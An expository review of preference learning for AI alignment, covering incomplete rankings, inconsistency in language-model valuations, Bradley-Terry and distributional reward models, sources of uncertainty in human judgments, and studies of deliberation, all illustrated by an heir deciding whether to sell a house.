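To learn preferences, developers usually make people pick one of two options. Benavoli and colleagues proved that this can make a rational person look irrational. They assume that she has two utility functions and that, when forced to choose, she combines them with a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. Let *a* be the lead of the first option over the second under one function, and *b* its lead under the other. Let *t* be the average weight on the first function and *τ* the weight's standard deviation. The probability that she picks the first option is then approximately

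Φ( [t·a + (1 − t)·b] / [τ·|a − b|] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives 0.5 when the top of the fraction is zero and approaches 1 as the fraction grows.

Suppose Mara holds two functions, A and B, at once and must repeatedly say whether to sell or keep. Selling leads by 10 under A and trails by 28 under B. If her weight on A averages 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.06, selling leads by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.28. She therefore says "sell" about 59 per cent of the time and "keep" the rest of the time. But she never wavers between the full price and half the price, because both functions rank the full price higher.

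A learner that assumes a complete ranking treats her reversals as mistakes. It infers that she slightly prefers selling and is careless, and it doesn't record the conflict. Benavoli and colleagues call the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start" because it forces such choices. That is a little strong. The proof depends on the weight varying, and someone who always used the same weight would look perfectly consistent. People also reverse themselves because they are tired or the options are nearly identical, so reversals don't prove that options are incomparable.

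The remedy is to let people say that they can't choose. In Drago and colleagues' version, a person can prefer the first option, prefer the second, call them equivalent, or call them incomparable. This makes learning harder. They proved that with two or more objectives, no model that treats the four answers sensibly has a convex loss function, so training may settle on a suboptimal solution. The learner also gets a range of defensible behaviors instead of a single best one. But Flanigan and Si found in simulations that reports of indecision can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Even a general "I can't decide", which doesn't separate conflict from indifference, helped.

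An assistant can combine a probability distribution with incomplete rankings. Benavoli and colleagues put a distribution over two utility functions and recovered both from 100 simulated choices in which the person could keep more than one option. Mara's assistant might assign a probability of 0.5 to her being in debt and therefore wanting to sell, and 0.5 to her being unable to rank selling and keeping. It could learn which is true from the bank statement. If she can't rank them, the assistant can stop looking for a hidden preference. Combining the two approaches seems best for her case because it separates what the assistant doesn't know from what Mara hasn't settled.

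### Do a language model's judgments fit one utility function?

Mara hasn't answered a hundred questions about houses, so her assistant would probably get its numbers by describing her to a language model and asking what she would pay. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one utility function could reproduce such answers.

In one experiment, six models were given written descriptions of what a person wants in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They estimated the most the person would pay for an item. They were also shown two items with prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. The two kinds of estimate should be consistent. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay up to $2,300 for an apartment listed at $2,000, and up to $2,600 for another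 listed at $2,200. The second is the better deal by $100, so its rent would have to rise by $100 to make them equally attractive. If the model directly estimates that the rent would have to fall by $50, its estimates differ not only in amount but also in which apartment the person should take.

Each model answered 300 questions 15 times. Ford and colleagues gave every item the dollar value that best fitted the answers, then measured how far the average answers still were from that fit. They did this separately for nine combinations of description and type of item. In five models, all nine combinations showed more inconsistency than chance would explain, and in the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, four did. The typical error was 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, but much larger for hotels.

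| Model | Error for hotels | Direct answer differs from sum of two steps (of 96) | Two kinds of question disagree (of 48) | Two kinds of question favor opposite offers (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.9% | 66 | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.9% | 51 | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.2% | 37 | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23.2% | 38 | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.0% | 53 | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 44.9% | 6 | 20 | 1 |

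The third column compares a direct answer about two offers with the sum of two answers that go through an offer in between. Qwen has the largest error for hotels but the fewest detected disagreements, probably because its answers vary more between calls, which makes a lasting discrepancy harder to detect.

A distribution over utility functions wouldn't explain these results. If a model drew a different utility function for each answer, always from the same distribution, its average answers would still fit the average of those functions. The test used averages, so such a model would have passed. The actual answers apparently depend on how the question is asked, which is a fact about the model, not the person. An assistant that asked in two ways and got two valuations of Mara's house could mistake the difference for spread in what she wants.

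Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, so nobody knows which kind of question comes closer to what people want, or whether people would do better. They also assumed that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price, an assumption that can fail when someone is short of money, as Mara may be.

### Does acting require a complete ranking?

The buyer wants an answer tonight, so the assistant must accept, refuse or let the offer lapse. Any of these puts one option ahead of the others. If the assistant acts often enough, its choices will imply something like a complete ranking, which may be a reason to write one down from the start.

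A choice may be justified even if no option is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses two requirements for a justified choice. One is that the chosen option be at least as good as every other. The economist Amartya Sen's weaker requirement is that it not be worse than any other, which options that can't be compared can meet. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the assumption that a rational agent has to maximize expected utility.

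But the weaker demand can lead to a series of bad swaps. Suppose someone chooses music over law, later switches to a legal career slightly worse than the one she turned down, and then to a musical career slightly worse than her first. No step takes her to a worse option than the one she leaves, but she ends up worse off than she began. She might even pay to get her first musical career back. The philosopher John Broome replies that in making her first choice she also decided against the worse versions, so she should stick to that choice unless she repudiates it. An assistant can follow this advice if it keeps a record of its choices and checks new offers against the options it has already given up.

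Incomplete rankings can also give odd results when chance is involved. In a case adapted from the philosopher Caspar Hare, a coin toss will decide whether Mara sells or keeps the house. Under the first plan, she sells on heads, keeps on tails, and gets $1,000 either way. Under the second, she keeps on heads, sells on tails, and gets nothing extra. If she can't rank selling and keeping even with $1,000 added to one of them, then neither plan is better on heads or on tails. Yet the first plan is obviously better overall, because it gives her the same chances of selling and keeping, plus $1,000. An assistant that stored only a list of unranked pairs might miss this, but one that stored several utility functions would not, because the first plan has the higher expected value under all of them.

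These replies still leave the assistant with several options, and it can write only one email, so it needs a rule for choosing. The rule doesn't have to be a claim about what Mara prefers. Flanigan and Si use a weighted sum of a person's priorities to measure errors in learning, but they explicitly don't claim that she most prefers the option with the highest sum. Similarly, the assistant could look for a tenant because renting out has the best mean, and record that this was its own rule and that Mara has expressed no preference. It could then honestly tell her so, and it wouldn't later use the tenancy as evidence that she likes being a landlord.

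This reply is right about what the assistant should believe. But the choice of rule is just as important, because Mara has to live with the tenant however the assistant labels its reasons.

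## What does a reward model that outputs a distribution measure?

To apply any rule for choosing, Mara's assistant needs numbers like the 10, −20 and 4 that her three candidates give to selling. A language model's estimates of what she would pay shift with the wording of the question. The assistant could instead use a reward model, which learns from many people's judgments. An ordinary reward model gives each option one score, but since 2023 researchers have built others that give each option a distribution of scores. That distribution can reflect only what is in the judgments, which vary for several quite different reasons, so it does not necessarily show the spread in what Mara would want on reflection.

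### How comparisons become scores

Most reward models learn from judges' choices between two responses. Developers assume that each response has a hidden score, *u*, and that the scores determine how often response *a* beats response *b*:

P(*a* beats *b*) = exp(*u*(*a*)) / [exp(*u*(*a*)) + exp(*u*(*b*))]

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1.1 gives 75 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log P for the response that won each comparison. If 75 out of 100 judges prefer *a* to *b*, and there are no other comparisons to fit, *a* ends up with a lead of log 3, or about 1.1.

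The formula treats the other 25 judges' choices as noise around a score that everyone shares, but those judges may want something else. Also, no set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which people prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* points out that such cycles can arise because different qualities decide different comparisons.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who was judging, which instructions they followed, what day it was, or a passing lapse of attention.

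### Why the scores follow Borda count

In the motivating case, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most are well off and would rather read something else.

Suppose that mentioning the grant is worth 10 to the 20 per cent of students who need it and −1 to everyone else, while leaving it out is worth 0. The mean value of mentioning it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But leaving it out wins 80 per cent of comparisons, so its fitted score is higher by log 4, or about 1.4. Asking more students would only make the estimate of that difference more precise.

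Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the scores rank any number of options by Borda count if judges compare every pair equally often. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The ranking follows because, at the best fit, the number of wins that the scores predict for an option must equal the number it actually won. Otherwise, raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. Higher scores predict more wins, so options that won more often get higher scores. The mathematician Zermelo found this equality between predicted and actual wins before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026).

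The house example shows how much this can matter. A reward model might be trained on a large group of heirs, of whom 55 per cent feel as Mara does under candidate A, 30 per cent as under B and 15 per cent as under C. Selling beats renting out for 55 per cent of them, and both beat keeping for 70 per cent.

| Option | Average share of comparisons won | Fitted score | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
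| Sell | 62.5% | 0.92 | 0.1 |
| Rent out | 57.5% | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Keep | 30% | 0 | 2.4 |

The reward model ranks selling first, although selling has the lowest mean. For the heirs who would bitterly regret a sale, the −20 counts only as a last place, just as a −2 would have. Borda count averages an option's position in each judge's own ranking, so it gives little weight to very strong feelings. This isn't always a fault, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warned that it could be quite dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences. But Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. An heir who wants to sell could help selling win by claiming to prefer keeping to renting out.

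Even when the majority prefers the option with the higher mean in every pair, the ranking can be wrong. In one of their examples, 60 per cent of judges value option *a* at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90 per cent value *b* at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values *c* at 2. Option *a* has by far the highest mean, at 6, and wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each rival. But *b* gets the top score because it wins 40 per cent against *a* and 90 per cent against *c*, an average of 65 per cent.

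The ordinary method works if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option, because the scores then rank the options by their means. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds the loss when people themselves choose noisily, as the Bradley-Terry formula describes. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. The best available mean utility is then at most [β/2 × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)]² times the mean utility of the Borda winner. This factor is 1.17 when β is 1 and 25 when β is 10. Noise helps because people rarely choose wrongly when they care a lot, so how often they err shows how strong their preferences are. If everyone chose without error, weak and strong preferences would lead to the same choices.

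### From one score to a distribution

In distributional preference learning, the reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each response, meant to cover the different values that the hidden context could produce. Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions. The mean-and-variance version outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution, and predicts

P(*a* beats *b*) = Φ( [μ(*a*) − μ(*b*)] / √[σ(*a*)² + σ(*b*)²] )

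where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The loss is again −log P for the response that won. Suppose *a*'s mean is 1 higher than *b*'s. If both standard deviations are 0.5, *a* should win 92 per cent of the time, but if both are 3, it should win only 59 per cent. Training can therefore account for a divided vote by moving the means together or by raising the standard deviations, and it settles on whichever fits the rest of the comparisons better.

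The categorical version instead puts a probability on each of ten evenly spaced scores. To predict how often *a* beats *b*, it adds up the probabilities of the pairs of scores in which *a* scores higher, plus half the probability of a tie. It can represent a response that half the judges love and half hate, which a single bell curve can't.

They used r² to measure how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset. This is the variance of the mean scores across responses, divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a response. r² is 1 if the responses explain all the variation in scores. In the house example, the three means have a variance of 5.9 and the average variance within an option is 63.9, so r² is 5.9 / 69.8, or 0.08, because almost all the variation comes from which candidate is right.

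However, no method can always recover the mean utilities from comparisons alone. Suppose option *a* is worth 0 to every judge. In one world, *b* is worth 3 to half the judges and −1 to the other half, so its mean is 1. In another, *b* is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its mean is −1. In both worlds, half the judges choose *a* and half choose *b*, so a method that uses only their choices must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one.

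Outputting a distribution doesn't avoid this. In the grant case, the mean-and-variance formula has to give mentioning the grant a lower mean than leaving it out to produce a 20 per cent win rate for mentioning it. A normal distribution's mean is also its median, so with two options the majority's choice always has the higher mean.

The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although the same judge compares both responses. Suppose two buyers want Mara's house and one offers $1,000 more. Heirs disagree widely about whether to sell, but all of them prefer the higher offer. If the score for each sale has a standard deviation of 13.3 and the means are almost equal, the formula predicts that the higher offer will win barely more than 50 per cent of the time. To fit the unanimous vote, training has to shrink the standard deviations or exaggerate the gap between the means.

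### What the 2023 tests found

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which people compared chatbot responses. In one half of the data, they chose the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. Even with the halves mixed and unlabeled, the objective could be inferred from the requests, because the harmlessness half consisted mostly of attempts to provoke bad behavior. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective, so they partly created the hidden context they were looking for.

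The mean-and-variance version gave an r² of 0.53 on the mixed data, compared with 0.89 on helpfulness alone and 0.77 on harmlessness alone. The categorical version gave 0.41 on the mixed data, compared with 0.63 and 0.53 respectively. Both versions detected the mixing, since r² was lowest on the mixed data. But an r² of 0.53 came from mixed data in one version and harmlessness data alone in the other, so r² is useful for comparing datasets under the same method but means little by itself.

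They then collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each jailbreak, they paired a safe response with a harmful one and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher. They also measured how often each model's scores matched people's judgments of which of two responses to an ordinary request was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Chooses by | Prefers harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
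|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | Score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | Score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | Score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | Both | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The 0.01 quantile is the score that a response has only a 1 per cent chance of falling below. One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful response had a higher mean score than the refusal because it was more helpful, but it also had a higher variance because it scored differently under the two objectives. Its 0.01 quantile was therefore lower than the refusal's.

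The improvement in safety came from choosing by a low quantile, not from learning a distribution in itself. When the reward models chose by the mean, both versions preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. Choosing by a low quantile didn't reduce the categorical version's accuracy on helpfulness, although that version was already two points less accurate than the standard model. The tests used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and a conflict that the researchers knew was there. They show that the method can find such a conflict without labels, but they don't show that it would find one nobody suspected.

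Judging the options for the house by a low quantile favors renting it out. The worst results under the three candidates are −20 for selling, 5 for renting out and 0 for keeping. A normal distribution with the same means and variances has 0.01 quantiles of about −31, 3.8 and −6. The ranking is the same, but the normal distribution makes every option look worse than it is under any candidate.

Choosing by a low quantile also depends on where we set each person's zero, which comparisons can't tell us. In the grant case, leaving the grant out is worth 0 to everyone and mentioning it is worth −1 to most students, so choosing by a low quantile means leaving it out. But we could just as well say that mentioning the grant is worth 0 to everyone. Leaving it out is then worth 1 to most students and −10 to those who need it, so choosing by a low quantile means mentioning it. Every student would answer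 every comparison the same way under both descriptions, and the means differ by 1.2 in both.

### Ratings, anchors and diffusion

Ratings avoid part of this problem because they show how good a response is as well as whether it beats another. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) trains a reward model on ratings to predict several quantiles at once. To fit the tenth percentile, for example, quantile regression penalizes a prediction above the actual rating nine times as heavily as one equally far below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a model that fits the average rating also recovers mean utility, even with hidden context. But this assumes that every judge uses the rating scale in the same way.

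Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, combined comparisons with a small number of ratings. They showed that in the mean-and-variance model, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted win rates unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine their true scale. This doesn't affect r² or the ranking of options by a quantile, but it matters if an assistant relies on the absolute size of the variance, for example by asking Mara a question whenever the variance exceeds a threshold.

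Their remedy is to label each response as above or below two fixed levels of quality. Suppose a response has an 84 per cent chance of exceeding level 4 and a 16 per cent chance of exceeding level 8. In a normal distribution, those levels are one standard deviation below and above the mean, so the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2.

Fang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on HelpSteer3, a dataset of divided judgments. On the RewardBench benchmark, accuracy was 79.4 per cent for Bradley-Terry, 78.7 for the plain mean-and-variance model and between 79.9 and 83.8 for the anchored models, which used the extra labels. With another dataset, MultiPref, accuracy also rose on RewardBench, but two of the three anchored models did slightly worse than Bradley-Terry on a second benchmark. Another reward model or an AI judge supplied the labels, so some of the gain may come from what that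 model had already learned about good responses. Picking responses by a lower quantile also gave better results, as scored by a separate reward model in place of people.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can produce a distribution of any shape, instead of assuming a bell curve. The model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score, as image generators turn noise into pictures. Each run gives a slightly different score, and 32 runs make up the distribution. The model averaged 66.2 across several benchmarks, compared with 66.1 for a normal-distribution model, 64.1 for a quantile model and 62.3 for a single-score model trained on the same data. A more recent single-score model, Skywork-Reward-V2, reached 76.9, so predicting a distribution is not what matters most for accuracy.

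Wang and colleagues also checked their distributions against people, using data in which several judges rated each response from 0 to 4. The helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points for 43 per cent of responses, and 24 per cent received both low and high ratings. The model's distributions were an average distance of 0.80 from the human ones, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that gave every response the same distribution. Distance here measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For ratings of correctness, the model did better than the baseline on this measure but slightly worse on two others.

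The model's distributions also had separate peaks more often when people disagreed. They had separate peaks for 63 per cent of the responses with both low and high ratings, compared with 38 per cent of those on which the judges nearly agreed. Separate peaks are therefore weak evidence that people are divided about a particular response.

The distributions were more useful for deciding when to abstain than for picking the better response. When the researchers set aside the 30 per cent of comparisons in which the two distributions were hardest to tell apart, accuracy on one set of helpfulness comparisons rose from 80.8 to 88.1 per cent. When the model had to pick a response every time, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean improved its results by less than 0.4 points.

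### Missing data, divided judges and undecided people

Suppose a reward model outputs a standard deviation of 13.3 for selling the house. This spread could have three causes, and the assistant should respond differently to each. If the training data included too few cases like Mara's, the assistant should collect more data. If the data included plenty of cases, but the heirs disagreed with each other although each was certain, it should find out which kind of heir Mara is. If the heirs were torn, so that each would have answered differently on another day, it should accept that Mara may not have made up her mind.

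Ensembles and Bayesian models measure the uncertainty that comes from having too little data. An ensemble consists of several reward models trained separately on the same task. If five of them all predict a 50 per cent win rate for *a*, their predictions consistently indicate that judges split evenly. If they predict 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, the average is the same, but the spread indicates that the data are insufficient to determine the win rate. Bayesian models measure this uncertainty by putting a probability distribution on the model's weights. The models in *RewardUQ* (2026) give an upper and a lower bound for each score, and the gap between the bounds represents the uncertainty due to limited data.

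Distributional preference learning was not meant to measure that. Siththaranjan and colleagues stressed that their distributions wouldn't shrink to a point even with unlimited data. Some later models separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses one random variable for ambiguity in people's preferences and another for uncertainty about the model's weights. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which concerns models that score steps of reasoning, combining ensemble disagreement with the uncertainty of a single prediction worked better than using either alone. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tests each kind of uncertainty separately, reversing some training labels to raise one and showing the model unfamiliar inputs to raise the other.

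But reversed labels could stand for careless judges or for judges who sincerely disagree, and an ensemble can't tell these apart however much data it has. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that no method can, if each judgment is anonymous and judges must pick a side. Three very different groups of judges could all split evenly:

| Who the judges are | Two different judges disagree | One judge, asked twice, disagrees with herself | Judges who abstain if they can |
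|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a view but applies it erratically | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose *a*, half always choose *b* | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so all guess | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer can measure lasting disagreement between judges by asking each judge the same question twice. Saravanan and colleagues define this disagreement as the variance between judges' average answers, with the two choices scored as +1 and −1. It equals twice the gap between the first two columns of percentages. Developers can also let judges abstain, to identify those who have no preference. With both kinds of data, a developer can average out the noise, personalize the model or ask more questions, depending on why the answers vary. Simulations confirmed that neither kind of data is enough by itself. The proof assumes that a judge's two answers are independent, which fails if she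 remembers her first answer and wants to look consistent.

Asking each person the same question several times can also show how much they care. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, assumed that each user chooses noisily, following the Bradley-Terry formula, so that stronger preferences produce more consistent choices. In the grant case, a student who needs the grant would choose to hear about it practically every time, while a student who mildly dislikes hearing about it would choose not to only 73 per cent of the time. One answer per student can't reveal this difference, however many students are asked, but several answers from each student begin to show it.

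Aiyer and Shao proved that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in mean utility between two options. Halving Δ adds a fixed number of repeats, whereas it quadruples the number a naive method needs. Even a few repeats may be hard to get. An early dataset from LM Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The method also assumes that people with equally strong preferences answer equally carelessly. If poorer students were more tired when they answered, their strong preference would look weak.

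People sometimes rate the same thing inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where one person rated the same or very similar material more than once. In one dataset, PRISM, 20 per cent of such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model.

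Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these are different failures. Nobody has a real preference about a greeting, so the ratings carry no information. The answer about Kanye can seem balanced or evasive, and the rating depends on which thought comes first. In 44 cases, someone gave identical material clearly different ratings. The researchers grouped 25 of these with the greeting and 14 with the Kanye answer. They sorted the cases by their own judgment of the content, and the cases are few.

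Such inconsistency can skew the combined result. In a second dataset, about harmful requests, the more consistent judges gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, and removing the least consistent judges reversed the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of requests. Consistency checks also can't detect when judges interpret the question differently. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "comforting" will answer consistently but disagree with people who read it as "informative". A researcher relying on repeated questions would count this as a lasting difference in preferences, although clearer instructions might remove it.

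### A latent variable for each user

Mara's assistant is concerned with only one person, so it could use a model that estimates which kind of judge she is. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) represents each user by a latent variable, a list of numbers that can't be observed directly. One part of the system takes a few of the user's past comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over those numbers. The reward model then uses the numbers as an extra input when it scores responses. If Mara's comparisons fit both A and B, the distribution covers both, and it should narrow as she answers more questions. The system can also use the distribution to pick the questions that would narrow it most.

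Other papers vary the design. *LoRe* (2025) describes PAL, an alternative that gives each user an ideal point in a space of possible responses. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that infers the reward from a few examples that someone supplies when using it. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts latent variables to training across many separate users' systems.

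These models come closest to the assistant's table of candidates, because their uncertainty is about one person. But developers may discard that uncertainty. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) tested a version of variational preference learning that sets the variance of the latent variable to zero during evaluation, so that results are consistent. For Mara, that would mean scoring every option for a single average profile between A and B, which might not match anything she would want.

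### Why none of this measures reflection

With enough repeated questions, chances to abstain and data about Mara herself, a reward model could distinguish uncertainty caused by missing data, disagreement among judges and her own indecision. Its distribution would still only describe what people say when asked. Suppose Mara chooses keeping over selling twenty times out of twenty. The ensemble's members agree, her latent variable has almost no variance, and she never abstains. Then she learns from her bank statement how large her debts are, and decides to sell. The model predicted her earlier answers correctly, but its low variance didn't measure how likely she was to change her mind after learning more.

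The reverse can happen too. Mara may give a different answer every evening because she is tired and upset, even though a quiet week would reliably lead her to rent the house out. Her answers would have high variance, but her reflective preference would have no spread. A person can therefore give stable answers to a repeated question without having a preference that is stable under reflection, or the other way around.

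More data of the same kind can't close this gap, because the model is trained to predict the next judgment, not the one a person would make after a month of thought. A developer could train on judgments from people who had gone through a specified process of reflection. The variance would then describe how reflective judgments differ, at least for that process and those participants.

A cheaper test would use existing reward models. Researchers could record a model's variance for a set of decisions, give people information and time to think about them, and check whether people changed their minds more often where the variance was high. Wang and colleagues compared their distributions with repeated ratings, which is a good test of whether a model captures disagreement, but the raters had not been asked to reconsider their answers.

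## What happens when people actually reflect?

The assistant could base its credences on what happened when other people reflected. Suppose researchers took a hundred heirs whose records look like Mara's, gave each a month with the accounts and the family letters, and found that 55 ended up like candidate A, 30 like B and 15 like C. The assistant would then have a good reason for the numbers in its table, at least for that way of reflecting. The existing studies are shorter and mostly about politics, but they show how far views move and how easily something else can be mistaken for reflection.

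### How far do views move?

People's answers vary when they are simply asked again, so a study of reflection needs a comparison group. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans read a neutral briefing on one of three policies, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public, and rated their agreement on a seven-point scale. For the next seven minutes, some watched an unrelated video, some wrote answers to reflection questions, and some talked to a chatbot. The chatbot was instructed to stay neutral and ask people what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Participants then rated the policy again, discussed it in groups of three, and rated it a last time.

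| Seven minutes spent | Changed their rating | Changed sides | Average movement before discussion | Average movement by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching an unrelated video | 17.4% | 6.4% | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| Reflecting alone | 23.0% | 7.4% | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Talking to the chatbot | 30.1% | 13.8% | 0.42 | 0.73 |

Since 17 per cent changed their rating after an irrelevant video, the conversation with the chatbot explains at most about 13 of the 30 percentage points in the last row. Most people didn't change their rating before the discussion. By the end, the total change was almost the same in every group, so the chatbot seems to have brought forward changes that talking to other people would have produced anyway.

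Li and colleagues take the equal totals as a sign that the chatbot didn't systematically steer people. The totals are some evidence of this, since the direction of movement didn't differ between the groups either. But the averages could be equal even if the chatbot's questions led some people to views they wouldn't otherwise have reached. Reflecting alone also left people with slightly more extreme views than watching the video did.

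Deliberative polls give people longer to reflect. A representative sample of people answers a survey, reads balanced briefings, talks in small groups, asks experts questions, and then answers the survey again. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two such polls held online in 2022 and 2023, with 6,342 and 1,529 participants. Thousands of other people answered the same surveys twice without deliberating.

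The researchers checked, for every pair of participants, whether the one who supported a proposal more strongly beforehand still did so afterwards. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. On the median question in 2022, τ was 0.248 among people who had deliberated, so about 62 per cent of pairs kept their order. Random answers would give 50 per cent. The figure was slightly higher, at 65 per cent, among people who answered the survey twice without deliberating. In 2023, it was 66 per cent with deliberation and 69 per cent without.

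People who deliberated therefore changed their opinions on nearly every question, but only a little more than people who didn't. Mara's feelings about her house are probably firmer than the opinions about metaverse rules measured in the 2022 poll. Still, if her assistant asks her the same question a month apart and gets different answers, it shouldn't assume that reflection changed her mind.

After deliberation, disagreement in the polls, measured by the variance of the answers, fell on most questions but rose on 39 per cent of them in 2022 and 9 per cent in 2023. It almost never rose among people who answered twice without deliberating. So talking a question through can reduce or increase disagreement, depending on the question. Because these figures measure agreement between people, they can't show whether one person would reach the same conclusion if they deliberated again.

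A third poll, held at American colleges, suggests why she might not. The organizers assigned 617 participants to rooms at random, and a language model rated each statement in the discussion as opposing the proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). When the average rating in a room was one point higher, opinions in that room moved about 1.6 points further toward the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. Even people who said nothing on the topic moved 1.2 points further. The link was stronger in rooms where speakers supported their views with examples. This is a correlation, and it could arise because people whom the briefing had already persuaded spoke in support. But if part of it is causal, a person's opinion after the discussion depends partly on who else was in the room.

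### Learning from one person's reflection

These studies describe groups, while Mara's assistant has to learn from Mara. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* describes a system that guides one user's reflection and turns the conversation into a reward model for that user. In the first test, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged whether a computer-controlled character, picking apples in an orchard that it shared with others, was behaving respectfully. The process had four steps:

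1. The system sorts recordings of the character's behavior into groups of similar ones and shows the user a typical example from each group.
2. The user says whether each example is respectful, and why.
3. A language model, GPT-3.5, guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others to consider. The user replies, and goes back over the examples if this has changed their mind.
4. The model predicts the user's verdict on new examples and asks about the one where it is least sure, meaning that its probabilities for "respectful" and "disrespectful" are closest together.

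The reward model is the same language model with the whole conversation in its prompt. Given a description of a new example, it outputs the more probable label, so the developers don't have to train anything for each user.

After the dialogue, each user labeled 50 scenarios, and the researchers checked how well several methods predicted the labels. In a second test, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

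| Method | Respectful behavior | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model with examples and explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on the user's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on all users' labels | 48% | 77% |

The scores for respectful behavior weight both labels equally, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The version with reflective dialogue scored higher than the version without it in both tests. It needed only four to six examples per user, compared with 30 for the neural networks. But the neural networks did much better on the car dilemmas, where users agreed more with each other, so the method is most useful when people differ and labels are scarce.

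One weakness of the comparison is that people labeled the scenarios after the dialogue. In interviews, several said that the system's guesses and suggestions had changed their idea of respect. The reflective model had access to that dialogue, unlike the version it was compared with, so some of its advantage may come from predicting its own effect on people. If an assistant asks Mara what her grandmother would have wanted and then correctly predicts that she will mention her grandmother, it hasn't learned much about her. The researchers could have tested for this by having people label some scenarios before the dialogue as well, or by giving similar users different suggestions.

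A helper also has to decide what to ask about next. Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026), in *Why This and Not That?*, studied a chatbot that helps people think through big life decisions. The chatbot sorts what they say into feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience. Normally it counts the thoughts and elaborations in each category and moves the conversation to the one with the fewest. For the study, it paused at 232 points where it would normally have done this, told the user about the imbalance, and asked why it might exist and where to go next.

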